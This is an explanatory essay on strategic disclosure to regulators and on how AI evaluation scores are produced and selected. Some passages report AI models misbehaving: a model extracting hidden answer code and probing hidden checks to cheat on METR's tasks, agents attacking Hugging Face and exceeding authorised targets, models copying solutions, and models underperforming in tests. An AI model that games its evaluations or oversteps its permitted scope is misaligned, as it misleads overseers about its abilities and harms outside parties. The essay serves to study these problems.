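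The board refused to adopt "asymmetric prudence", under which companies systematically recognise losses earlier than gains. Supporters argued that investors care more about losses, and that the asymmetry limits managers' pay and stops today's shareholders from taking money at the expense of future ones. The board answered that a general requirement might prevent companies from recording any gain before a sale, even where investors need that information, as with many financial instruments. Depending on its form, the requirement might also let a company record an asset below an unbiased estimate of its value, which the board said could not be a faithful representation. Accounts are also only one of the factors that determine pay and dividends.

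In practice the board still allows a good deal of asymmetry. Its framework permits impairment tests, and its standard on uncertain liabilities and assets sets a different threshold for recording each. The board considers such rules neutral if it chose them to give relevant and faithful information rather than to sway readers either way. IFAC's *Never Ending Story Prudence and IFRS* (2015), commenting on the draft of these changes, objected that the board was "defining away a conflict between neutrality and prudence". The objection has some force, because companies following these rules will still report some losses sooner than equally likely gains.

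The FASB made no matching change in 2018. It completed its framework in 2024 with a chapter on measurement, but the Ohio Society of CPAs' *FASB issues final chapter of its conceptual framework* (2024) notes that concepts statements don't change accounting rules by themselves. Individual US rules can therefore remain conservative even though the framework no longer lists conservatism as a quality of good information. *Conservatism as a Defining Principle for Accounting* criticises both boards' frameworks and argues that conservative accounts give investors useful information about an investment's uncertainty.

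The boards also prefer neutrality because the accounts are mainly for investors and lenders, who use them for many different decisions. In 2010 the IASB rejected proposals to make financial stability an objective of accounting, partly because a regulator concerned with stability might want companies to delay reporting some changes in value, while investors would want to know about them. It expected regulators to find much of what they needed in accounts written for investors. A regulator that designs a form for its own use, to decide whether to allow one model's release, has fewer readers to satisfy.

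## What do firms report when they choose the tilt themselves?

Accounting standards require companies to tilt their reports in a particular direction, but firms also have their own reasons for tilting what investors, rivals or regulators read. A firm that can't lie can often still leave information out.

### Why silence gives a firm away

Suppose three firms have each run a test whose results anyone can check. The results put the chance that a firm's model is dangerous at 10 percent for the first firm, 60 percent for the second and 80 percent for the third. The regulator knows the three results but not which firm got which, so it starts with the average, 50 percent, for each. Every firm wants to look as safe as possible.

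If nobody publishes, all three firms stay at 50 percent. The 10 percent firm can do better by publishing. The regulator then knows that the two silent firms have results of 60 and 80 percent, and puts each at 70. Now the 60 percent firm gains by publishing too. Only the 80 percent firm is left, and the regulator can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this unravelling, and Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, trace it back at least to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

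Unravelling would leave regulators with little need for reporting rules, but it works only if the regulator is sure that each firm has a result to publish. Suppose there are sixty firms and only half of them ran the test, with ten firms getting each of three results. The thirty untested firms can't prove that they have no result to publish. Once the ten safest firms have published, fifty firms are silent, and the average chance of danger among them is 58 percent. Firms with results of 60 or 80 percent are then better off staying silent.

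Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the general formula, in a model that follows work by Dye from 1985. If p is the chance that a firm has a result and h is the share of results that it would hide:

belief after silence = [(1 − p) × prior + p × h × average hidden result] / (1 − p + p × h)

In the example, the 60 percent firm publishes only if p is above 60 percent. The 80 percent firm hides its result unless the regulator is certain it ran the test. The regulator is still right on average, but it overestimates the danger from untested firms and greatly underestimates the danger from the worst firms. Hiding reduces the informativeness of the firms' reports by about a quarter, from 0.043 to 0.032.

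Kartik and colleagues also ask whether a firm discloses more when other firms report on the same question, such as whether a training method they all use is dangerous. If neither disclosing nor hiding has a direct downside, the other firms make no difference. If disclosing has a direct downside, such as taking up lawyers' time or giving away secrets, each firm discloses less when the others disclose more. If hiding has a direct downside, each firm discloses more when the others do. Hiding can be expensive. In 2015 the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

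Both effects depend on how a firm expects other firms' evidence to change the regulator's estimate. Suppose Arden privately puts the danger at 60 percent, and the regulator would put it at 70 if Arden stayed silent. If disclosure is costly, the cost might just cancel the benefit of correcting the regulator. But Arden thinks 60 percent is right, so it expects any evidence from Brill to move the regulator's estimate toward 60 anyway. That makes silence less harmful, so Arden stays silent. Now suppose that hiding evidence risks a fine, and that the regulator would put the danger at only 50 percent if Arden stayed silent. Arden expects Brill's evidence to raise that estimate toward 60, so it has less to gain from hiding and less reason to risk the fine.

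When disclosure is costly, adding a firm can therefore leave the reader worse off, even if the new firm wants to push the reader in the opposite direction.

### Misreporting that fools nobody

C. Michael Armstrong, the former head of AT&T, claimed that false accounts at its competitor WorldCom had driven AT&T into layoffs and an unprofitable price war. Bagnoli and Watts (2010) started from this claim in *Oligopoly, Disclosure, and Earnings Management*, which models two Cournot competitors. Each firm knows its own production costs but not its rival's, and each publishes a report that it can distort at a cost.

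The cement market shows why a firm would tilt its report. Carver and Dunn normally make 40 tonnes each and earn 1,600 each. If Carver could convince Dunn that Carver's cost per tonne was 15 lower than it is, Dunn would cut its output to 35 tonnes. Carver would then make 42.5 tonnes and earn about 1,806.

Suppose Dunn expects this and adds 15 to whatever cost Carver reports. Carver's understatement now gains it nothing. But if Carver reported honestly, Dunn would overestimate Carver's costs by 15 and expand to 45 tonnes, and Carver's profit would fall to about 1,406. Carver therefore has to understate its costs by 15 for Dunn to estimate them correctly.

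In this calculation, misreporting changes only the reports. In Bagnoli and Watts's model, both firms understate their costs and neither is fooled, yet total output falls, the price rises and both earn more from their sales. They understate costs more in more profitable markets. If one firm can misreport at lower cost than the other, it misreports more, and it produces and earns more than it would if all costs were public.

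Heinle and Verrecchia (2016), in *Bias and the Commitment to Disclosure*, show that a distortion costs investors information only if they are unsure what the firm wants. In their model, a firm's bias depends on how much it cares about its share price, how much weight investors give its report, and how costly the bias is:

bias = desire for a high share price × weight of the report / cost of bias

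Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the cost is 1. If every firm's desire for a high price is 4, every firm adds 2 to its earnings, and investors subtract 2. If the desire is 2 for half of the firms and 6 for the rest, the first half add 1 and the rest add 3. Investors who can't tell them apart still subtract 2, so they underestimate the first group's earnings by 1 and overestimate the second group's by 1.

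Heinle and Verrecchia also find that each firm biases its report less when more firms report, because investors then give each report less weight. The same happens when the firms' fortunes are more closely linked. But closer links also reduce the number of firms that commit to reporting, which works against the reduction in bias.

That model assumes that all firms report at once. In *Sequential Reporting Bias*, Aghamolla, Guttman and Petrov (2022) let one of two firms report first. They find that the first firm always manipulates its report more than it would if both reported together, even if the firms differ in every respect the model allows.

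This happens because the second firm learns something about its own value from the first firm's report, so it relies less on its private evidence. Investors then learn less new information from the second report. They compensate by giving more weight to the first report, which gives the first firm more reason to manipulate it. The second firm may manipulate more or less than before, but investors always know less overall. Closer links between the firms can also make the first firm manipulate more, whereas they reduce manipulation when the firms report together.

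### Publishing the best of several runs

Di Tillio and colleagues find that when a firm runs a test several times and publishes only the best score, that score can be more informative than one from a single run, if the reader knows how many runs there were.

Suppose safe models score one point higher than dangerous ones on average, with random error in every run. The regulator thinks both kinds are equally likely and approves a model if its published score is above the best cut-off for the procedure. The share of wrong decisions then depends on the shape of the error distribution.

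| Shape of the random error | Wrong decisions with one run | Wrong decisions with the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 31% | 22% |
| Gumbel | 32% | 32% |
| Exponential | 18% | 31% |

With a bell curve, very high scores are rare, so the best of five runs varies less than a single run. Its standard deviation is about 0.67, compared with 1 for a single run, which makes it a steadier measure even though it is always flattering. An exponential error has a fixed minimum and a long upper tail, so a dangerous model can get a score too low for any safe model, which proves that it is dangerous. A single run of a dangerous model gives such a score 63 percent of the time, but all five runs are that low only 10 percent of the time, so a firm that publishes only its best score usually leaves out the most useful evidence.

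The exact condition depends on F(x), the probability that the random error is no larger than x. As x rises, −log F(x) shrinks toward zero. If it shrinks at an ever faster percentage rate, as with the bell curve, more runs always help the reader. If the rate slows, as with the exponential, more runs always hurt. The rate is constant only for the Gumbel distribution, where selection raises every score by the same amount. The reader can subtract that amount, so a firm gains nothing by paying for extra runs.

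If the error follows a bell curve, a reader can learn the truth exactly from the best score in the limit of infinitely many runs. If the error is exponential, the reader does no better in that limit than with a Gumbel error. Di Tillio and colleagues prove similar results for firms that publish several of their best scores. The condition they use there is somewhat stricter but gives the same answer for these three distributions.

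If a firm reruns a test until the score passes some bar, the published score is a random draw from the scores above that bar, which statisticians call truncation. With a bell-curve error, truncation makes the reader worse off, although publishing the best of a fixed number of runs makes the reader better off.

The benefit also depends on whether the reader knows the number of runs. If the regulator in the example thinks it is seeing a single run, it will approve 84 percent of the dangerous models, and 42 percent of its decisions will be wrong. In an earlier draft, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found that uncertainty about the number of runs tends to hurt the reader, although the selected score can still be better than a random one. They also found that selection can help even an unsuspecting reader if that reader starts out strongly inclined to reject, because it prevents more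 wrong rejections than it causes wrong approvals.

Another assumption is that the errors in different runs are independent. If the solutions to two of Brill's break-in tasks were in its model's training data, that would raise the score in every run, and the best of five runs would contain the same error as the first.

Real readers may not correct for selection at all. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, cite experiments in which people trusted selected evidence too much, and model a reader who averages whatever two opposed advocates show. In their example, a fifth of all observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows only 4s, with the same number of observations each, the reader estimates 6.5.

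Cao and Sun solve this by assigning each observation a slot in advance and leaving it empty if the observation's owner withholds the result. One advocate then fills a fifth of its slots with 9s, the other fills four fifths of its slots with 4s, and the average of what the reader sees is close to 5. This works because an advocate can't fill a withheld result's slot with a more favourable result. It also requires an opponent who publishes the other side, which a developer reporting on its own model doesn't have.

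### What a regulator learns from competing firms

A regulator that can't check what firms tell it has only their advice to go on. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator that must approve or prohibit a new technology that could help or harm society. An incumbent dominates the existing market, and entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. If it does, the firm with the best new product takes the whole market. The regulator doesn't care which firm wins, but it suffers an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough to count as harmful.

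If the incumbent is the only firm developing the technology, it recommends approval exactly when its new product is better than its old one. The regulator wants the same thing, so it can follow the advice.

Competition breaks this alignment. The incumbent now recommends approval only if the new technology is an improvement and the incumbent would win the new market. It never recommends anything harmful, but it doesn't support a good technology that would let an entrant replace it. An entrant has nothing to lose, so it recommends approval whenever it would win, however poor its product. The regulator can therefore learn from the entrant's advice who would win, but not whether the product is good.

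The model has the following implications if each firm's new product has an even chance of being better than the old one and the regulator prohibits the technology unless given a reason to allow it.

| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product beats the old one | Chance that the regulator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

As more firms compete, the technology becomes more valuable and the regulator becomes less likely to approve it. Callander and Li find that such a regulator would do better to give the incumbent a monopoly.

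The pattern changes when there are enough firms for the regulator to expect a good product without any advice. The regulator then approves the technology if at least one firm recommends it. If none does, the entrants' silence means that the incumbent would win the new market, and the incumbent would oppose winning it only if the new product was worse than the old one. The regulator's mistakes also change from blocking good technologies to approving harmful ones. A regulator that is extremely averse to harm never makes this change, however many firms there are.

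Callander and Li's main historical example is FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM broadcasts would interfere with AM radio and television. The regulator imposed restrictions that delayed FM for well over a decade. The story fits the model, but it is weak evidence for it because Callander and Li chose it as an illustration.

Callander and Li's result also depends on the assumption that firms lobby only when they have something to gain. Without it, three or more firms could all tell the truth, because the regulator could spot a single firm that disagreed with the rest. The model also excludes hard evidence. Callander and Li count advanced AI among the technologies that fit the model, because a mistake could be hard to reverse, but AI developers can show a regulator test results. The model therefore applies best to claims that no available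 test can settle, such as how a new system will affect society over ten years.

A required tilt would do little for this regulator. An entrant recommends approval because it would win, and a rule about doubtful results doesn't change that. Callander and Li instead suggest changing the market, such as by delaying competition so that the incumbent would lose less from approval, or by allowing takeovers.

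### Tests that a firm would rather not run

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) shows how a regulator's demand to see everything can backfire when the firm decides how much to find out. Banks use their own statistical models to estimate risk, and regulators rely on those models to decide what the banks may do.

In their main example, a bank owes 1 and has 1 in cash plus some other assets. It can invest the cash in a project that returns 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely states of the world.

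| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project succeeds | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Project's net value to everyone | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Project's net value to the bank's shareholders | −0.17 | +0.22 | −0.08 | +0.60 |

The shareholders' payoff is higher than everyone's combined payoff in the first three states because the bank's lenders bear part of the loss if the project fails. The regulator wants the bank to invest only in state 4, while the shareholders also want to invest in state 2.

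The bank can build a precise model, which identifies the state, or a rough one, which shows only whether the world is in state 1. Suppose the regulator sees every model. If the bank builds the precise model, the regulator allows the project only in state 4, and the shareholders expect to gain 0.15. If the bank builds only the rough model, the regulator allows the project in states 2, 3 and 4, because it is worthwhile on average across those states. The shareholders then expect to gain 0.185, so the bank builds only the rough model. The expected value to everyone is 0.05.

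If the regulator agrees to look only at the rough model, the bank builds both models, shows the regulator the rough one, and privately uses the precise one to avoid investing in state 3. This doubles the expected value to everyone to 0.10, so the regulator benefits from limiting what it looks at.

This reverses if the bank owes only 0.8. The shareholders then bear more of the losses, so precise information is worth more to them. They expect 0.15 from the precise model and 0.125 from the rough one, so the bank builds the precise model even though the regulator will see it. The expected value to everyone rises to 0.15. In general, Leitner and Yilmaz find that full monitoring is best when a firm's private benefit from information is either very high or very low. A firm with a very high benefit investigates even when fully monitored, while one with a very low benefit would investigate only if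 the regulator gave up almost all monitoring.

Some evidence suggests that banks understate risk when they report to regulators. Leitner and Yilmaz cite a study of German loans by Behn, Haselmann and Vig. Some of the loans had moved to a system based on the banks' own risk estimates. The banks reported lower default probabilities for these loans than for loans still under the old system, but they charged higher interest on them, and more of them defaulted.

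A pessimistic tilt could also discourage testing. If every doubtful result counts as dangerous, a firm has less reason to run a test that will probably be inconclusive. The rule avoids this problem if it treats an untested model as dangerous too, since the firm then has nothing to lose by testing.

### Warnings between rivals

Regulators mostly worry that developers will make their models look too safe, but a developer that receives a warning from a competitor worries that the competitor is exaggerating the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, considers two AI labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

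In the model, labs can fall into a trap where both set their thresholds for action too high because each fears losing its place in the race, and even compelling warnings fail to produce a joint response. A lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse can also destroy trust in the evidence the labs share. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify it alone.

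Even a little exaggeration can make a warning useless. Suppose Brill thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a serious danger and will pause its work only if that rises to 60 percent. Arden always warns Brill if the danger is real. If Arden also warns Brill in more than one in six of the harmless cases, Brill will ignore all of its warnings, including the true ones.

A required tilt would affect these warnings too. A full pessimistic tilt makes a "safe" report most convincing to a regulator, but it also makes a warning least convincing to a rival, so a rival with a high threshold for action might ignore it. Under a full optimistic tilt, a warning is proof of danger, provided the rival believes that the firm is following the rule.

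### When firms work against a required tilt

A conservative rule can offset managers' exaggeration, as Gao argued, but firms can also exaggerate to offset a rule. Suppose the regulator orders firms to report every doubtful result of the break-in test as dangerous. If firms secretly report half of the doubtful models as safe, they cancel the tilt, and 30 percent of the models labeled "safe" are dangerous. A regulator that assumed that firms were following the rule would be certain that all of those models were safe. It would be better off with a neutral form that it understood.

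The regulator can't correct for this with a single adjustment, because firms are unlikely to break the rule equally often. Bagnoli and Watts's result suggests that a firm that can misreport easily will offset more of the tilt, and Aghamolla and colleagues' result suggests the same of the first firm to report. The regulator needs to know the tilt each firm actually applies, which may be quite different from the required one.

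Running a test several times is harder to police, because the firm can follow the rule in every run. It also affects the two directions of tilt very differently. Suppose firms run the break-in test three times independently and submit the most reassuring result. The informativeness scores below are for a regulator who knows that firms do this.

| Label for doubtful results | Informativeness, one run | Informativeness, best of three | Chance of danger after "safe", one run | Chance of danger after "safe", best of three |
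|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "dangerous" | 0.0625 | 0.161 | 0% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 0.040 | 0.041 | 30% | 40% |
| All "safe" | 0.0625 | 0.008 | 37.5% | 48% |

Under the pessimistic rule, extra runs give the firm more chances to prove that a safe model is safe, but they can never prove that a dangerous one is. A "safe" label therefore means the same thing however many runs there were, and the regulator can rely on it without knowing the number. But a regulator unaware of the extra runs would underestimate the chance of danger after an alarm, which rises from 62.5 to 82 percent. Under the optimistic rule, the firm has to report a dangerous model as dangerous only if all three runs prove the danger, which happens 6 percent of the time, so the report becomes almost worthless.

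The pessimistic rule has this advantage only if clear results are always correct. Suppose instead that a run gives a clear "safe" result for 60 percent of safe models and 10 percent of dangerous ones, as in QuantEcon's example. Under the pessimistic rule, the chance that a model reported as "safe" is dangerous is 14 percent if the firm runs the test once, 22 percent if it reports the best of three runs and 39 percent if it reports the best of ten. A regulator that doesn't know how many times the firm ran the test can't tell which figure to use.

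## How are AI capability and safety evaluations produced?

The people who run an evaluation choose the tasks, the version of the model, the tools it can use and the method of grading. A developer can also rerun a test and submit the best result. Each of these choices can change the result before anyone fills in a form.

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, evaluated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

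A higher capability score is more alarming to a regulator, but a higher safety score can be good news, for instance if it counts refusals of criminal requests.

### Choosing the tasks

METR's test has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors first attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one person finishes in two hours and another in eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR then estimates the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, called the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the time it takes, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

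Two features of METR's method raise the time horizon. The contractors know less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day, so they take longer and the task looks harder than it is. The tasks are also self-contained and can be graded by a computer, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. However, METR leaves out the times of contractors who failed, which probably lowers the horizon because they would presumably have needed longer than the rest.

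The choice of tasks can affect the estimate for the same model. When METR (2026) revised the test in January, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR remeasured 14 models, and their estimates changed somewhat.

Faulty tasks are a bigger problem in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding test. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects, and a model must add a feature so that the software passes hidden checks. In eight months, the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent. OpenAI then audited the test in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

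The auditors first ran an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also examined each flagged task in a separate review, which found 249 to be broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both would miss any faults in those tasks.

Three of the four common faults lower scores. Some hidden checks require details that aren't in the instructions, some instructions leave out requirements that a programmer couldn't guess, and some are misleading. The fourth fault raises scores, because the checks are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1 percent in the AI-assisted review.

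It is also unclear whether the broken tasks make scores too high or too low overall. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed some broken ones. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72 percent, if it passed every broken task, to 100 percent. Scores can also rise because a model finds the answer instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records.

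OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro after the audit. Only that February, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended the test as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, which was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks had appeared in training data.

### Which version of the model, and with which safeguards?

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. Safeguards lower capability scores because a model that refuses to attack a network will score badly on a hacking test even if it could carry out the attack. Testing with safeguards on is appropriate for measuring how much help an ordinary user could get.

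Turning off a model's safeguards usually makes the result of a safety evaluation more alarming. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The whole difference can be credited to better behaviour only if both models ran under the same conditions. OpenAI also designed the test after seeing how the older model failed.

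A developer can also submit a version that the public won't get. In 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 model on a popular leaderboard. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

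Academic researchers tend to err in the other direction, because they often test models after better ones are available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the models in over 12,000 papers with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on an index of general ability from the research group Epoch AI, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

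That gap depends heavily on guesses about when the researchers ran their tests, because only 18 percent of the full papers give a date. In the 746 papers that give a date and use a model with a score on the index, the median gap is 3.52 points, about a third as large. These papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but a reader correcting for old models would have to choose between two very different adjustments.

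### Bringing out the model's full ability

A language model can't do a long task alone. Testers connect it to software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, passes it information and carries out its actions. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the larger test. Keeping the two sets of tasks separate is important because adjusting the harness on the test tasks would raise the score.

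Poor elicitation lowers the score, sometimes by a lot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, had to exploit a common type of software flaw. It initially succeeded in 5 percent of cases. With a better harness, it succeeded in 71 percent on the first try, and in all of them when it could try repeatedly.

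A failed test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. Breaking into a network shows that a model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model can't or that the testers didn't find the right tools or instructions. Suppose a regulator starts with a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and models without the skill always fail the test. A failure lowers that probability to 9 percent if the testers bring out the skill in 90 percent of the models that have it, but only to 33 percent if they bring it out in half.

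A model may also perform below its ability in a test, whatever the testers do.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that, under current methods, more testing cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody can tell when elicitation is as good as possible. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers only have to be better than the misusers at eliciting those capabilities. Testers could have an advantage over amateurs, for instance by retraining the model on dangerous tasks, but not necessarily over a government. The advantage also disappears if someone steals the model and can retrain it too.

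Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, show how much the harness can matter. The games test general learning rather than dangerous capabilities. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for one model at six settings of reasoning effort.

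| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Second harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best score is 62.7 percent on the first harness and 99.9 percent on the second. The second harness also cost less, so higher spending doesn't explain its higher score.

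OpenAI had campaigned for such a change before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model had to work out each game again and again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

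OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is a good one for anyone who wants to know what the model can do, because OpenAI's products use these settings. The standard harness is better for comparing developers, since every model plays under the same conditions. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels, but people who quote the scores can easily leave the labels out. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage put Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had played with the standard harness.

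### How many attempts?

Allowing more attempts raises a capability score if one success is enough. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Astra scored 99.2 percent "within four attempts" on one test of analysing software. If attempts at the same task are independent, the success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent. The four-attempt score may be the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying, while the single-attempt rate matters more for a task that allows only one chance.

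METR runs each task six separate times. It also checks that the model was allowed enough tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, because a model that runs out will fail tasks it could have finished.

Real attempts at the same task are often far from independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even unlimited attempts would presumably raise its success rate on these tasks to only about two-thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, six attempts would have been enough to solve 98 percent of the tasks.

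### When the model cheats

Even when a computer can check the answer, a model may get the correct one by cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden checks were. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

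| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

These attempts resemble Arden's three hinted successes. The usual rule counts them all as failures, which a regulator would consider optimistic because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes is too pessimistic if the question is whether the model can write the software. A regulator worried about break-ins might disagree, since finding hidden code is itself a worrying skill.

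Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most. The resulting interval is so wide that it includes almost any value.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Any cheating that this process misses is another source of error, because it counts as success and raises the score. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also change how much a model cheats.

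### From a score to a verdict

To combine the runs, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of a task, then finds the length at which that chance is 50 percent. It also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter. A regulator that compared the 80 percent figure with a fixed danger threshold would issue fewer warnings than one that used the 50 percent figure.

The curve becomes unreliable above 16 hours because the test has too few long tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes this as a general problem. A task is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. As models improve, the easy tasks no longer distinguish between them, and only a few hard ones still do.

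METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgment on other test scores OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI ability.

That may well have been right, but it means the verdict did not come from comparing a score with a threshold. It is also hard to say whether such a judgment leans toward optimism or pessimism. Relying on the trend makes a false alarm less likely when a score is extremely high, but it would also make an alarm less likely for a model that really had jumped ahead.

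### Twenty-seven private versions of one model

Developers can test several versions of a model in private before the public sees any score. The best evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard on which visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

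In a test of how much a second try could help, the same model entered twice scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between those scores. Two different versions of a larger model then scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the first gap was within the expected statistical error, and that any developer could enter as many versions as it liked if there was capacity. Arena is right about the error, but developers can still gain from entering many versions. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95 percent intervals, choosing the highest-scoring of 27 identical entries would add about 22 points to the score on average.

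The gain from choosing among versions that really differ is harder to estimate. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

Private testing can also help a developer because entering more versions lets it collect more of the visitors' questions, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix that was 70 percent these data, its success rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Repeating the test would not remove this gain, even though it overstates the model's general ability.

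As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows developers to test several versions privately. A score from private testing remains preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, and a model that gets early access to the leaderboard must match the one its developer later releases. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the first score, but they don't show how many other versions the developer tried, which readers need to know to correct the score for selection.

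### Who writes the tests, and who pays?

In a keynote at a Stanford workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside tests aren't always independent of the companies either. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which keeps them hidden so that models can't train on them. OpenAI paid for the set's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this. The arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced the score of its o3 model.

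Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI used the answers in training, and access alone doesn't prove that it did. Any such use would raise the score by an unknown amount. Hiding the problems also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) notes that Epoch AI later updated the questions after an internal review found errors in some of them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also cites research showing that outside evaluators often get much lower scores than developers report. Developers may be inflating their scores, for instance with unusual prompts, but it is just as possible that outsiders are worse at bringing out a model's ability, as the first ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. A regulator that assumed the lower score was accurate might therefore underestimate the danger.

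*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they test pay them. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI gives outside evaluators funding or subsidised computing power, and that the company says payment never depends on the results. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may still feel some pressure.

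METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the June post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on such information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

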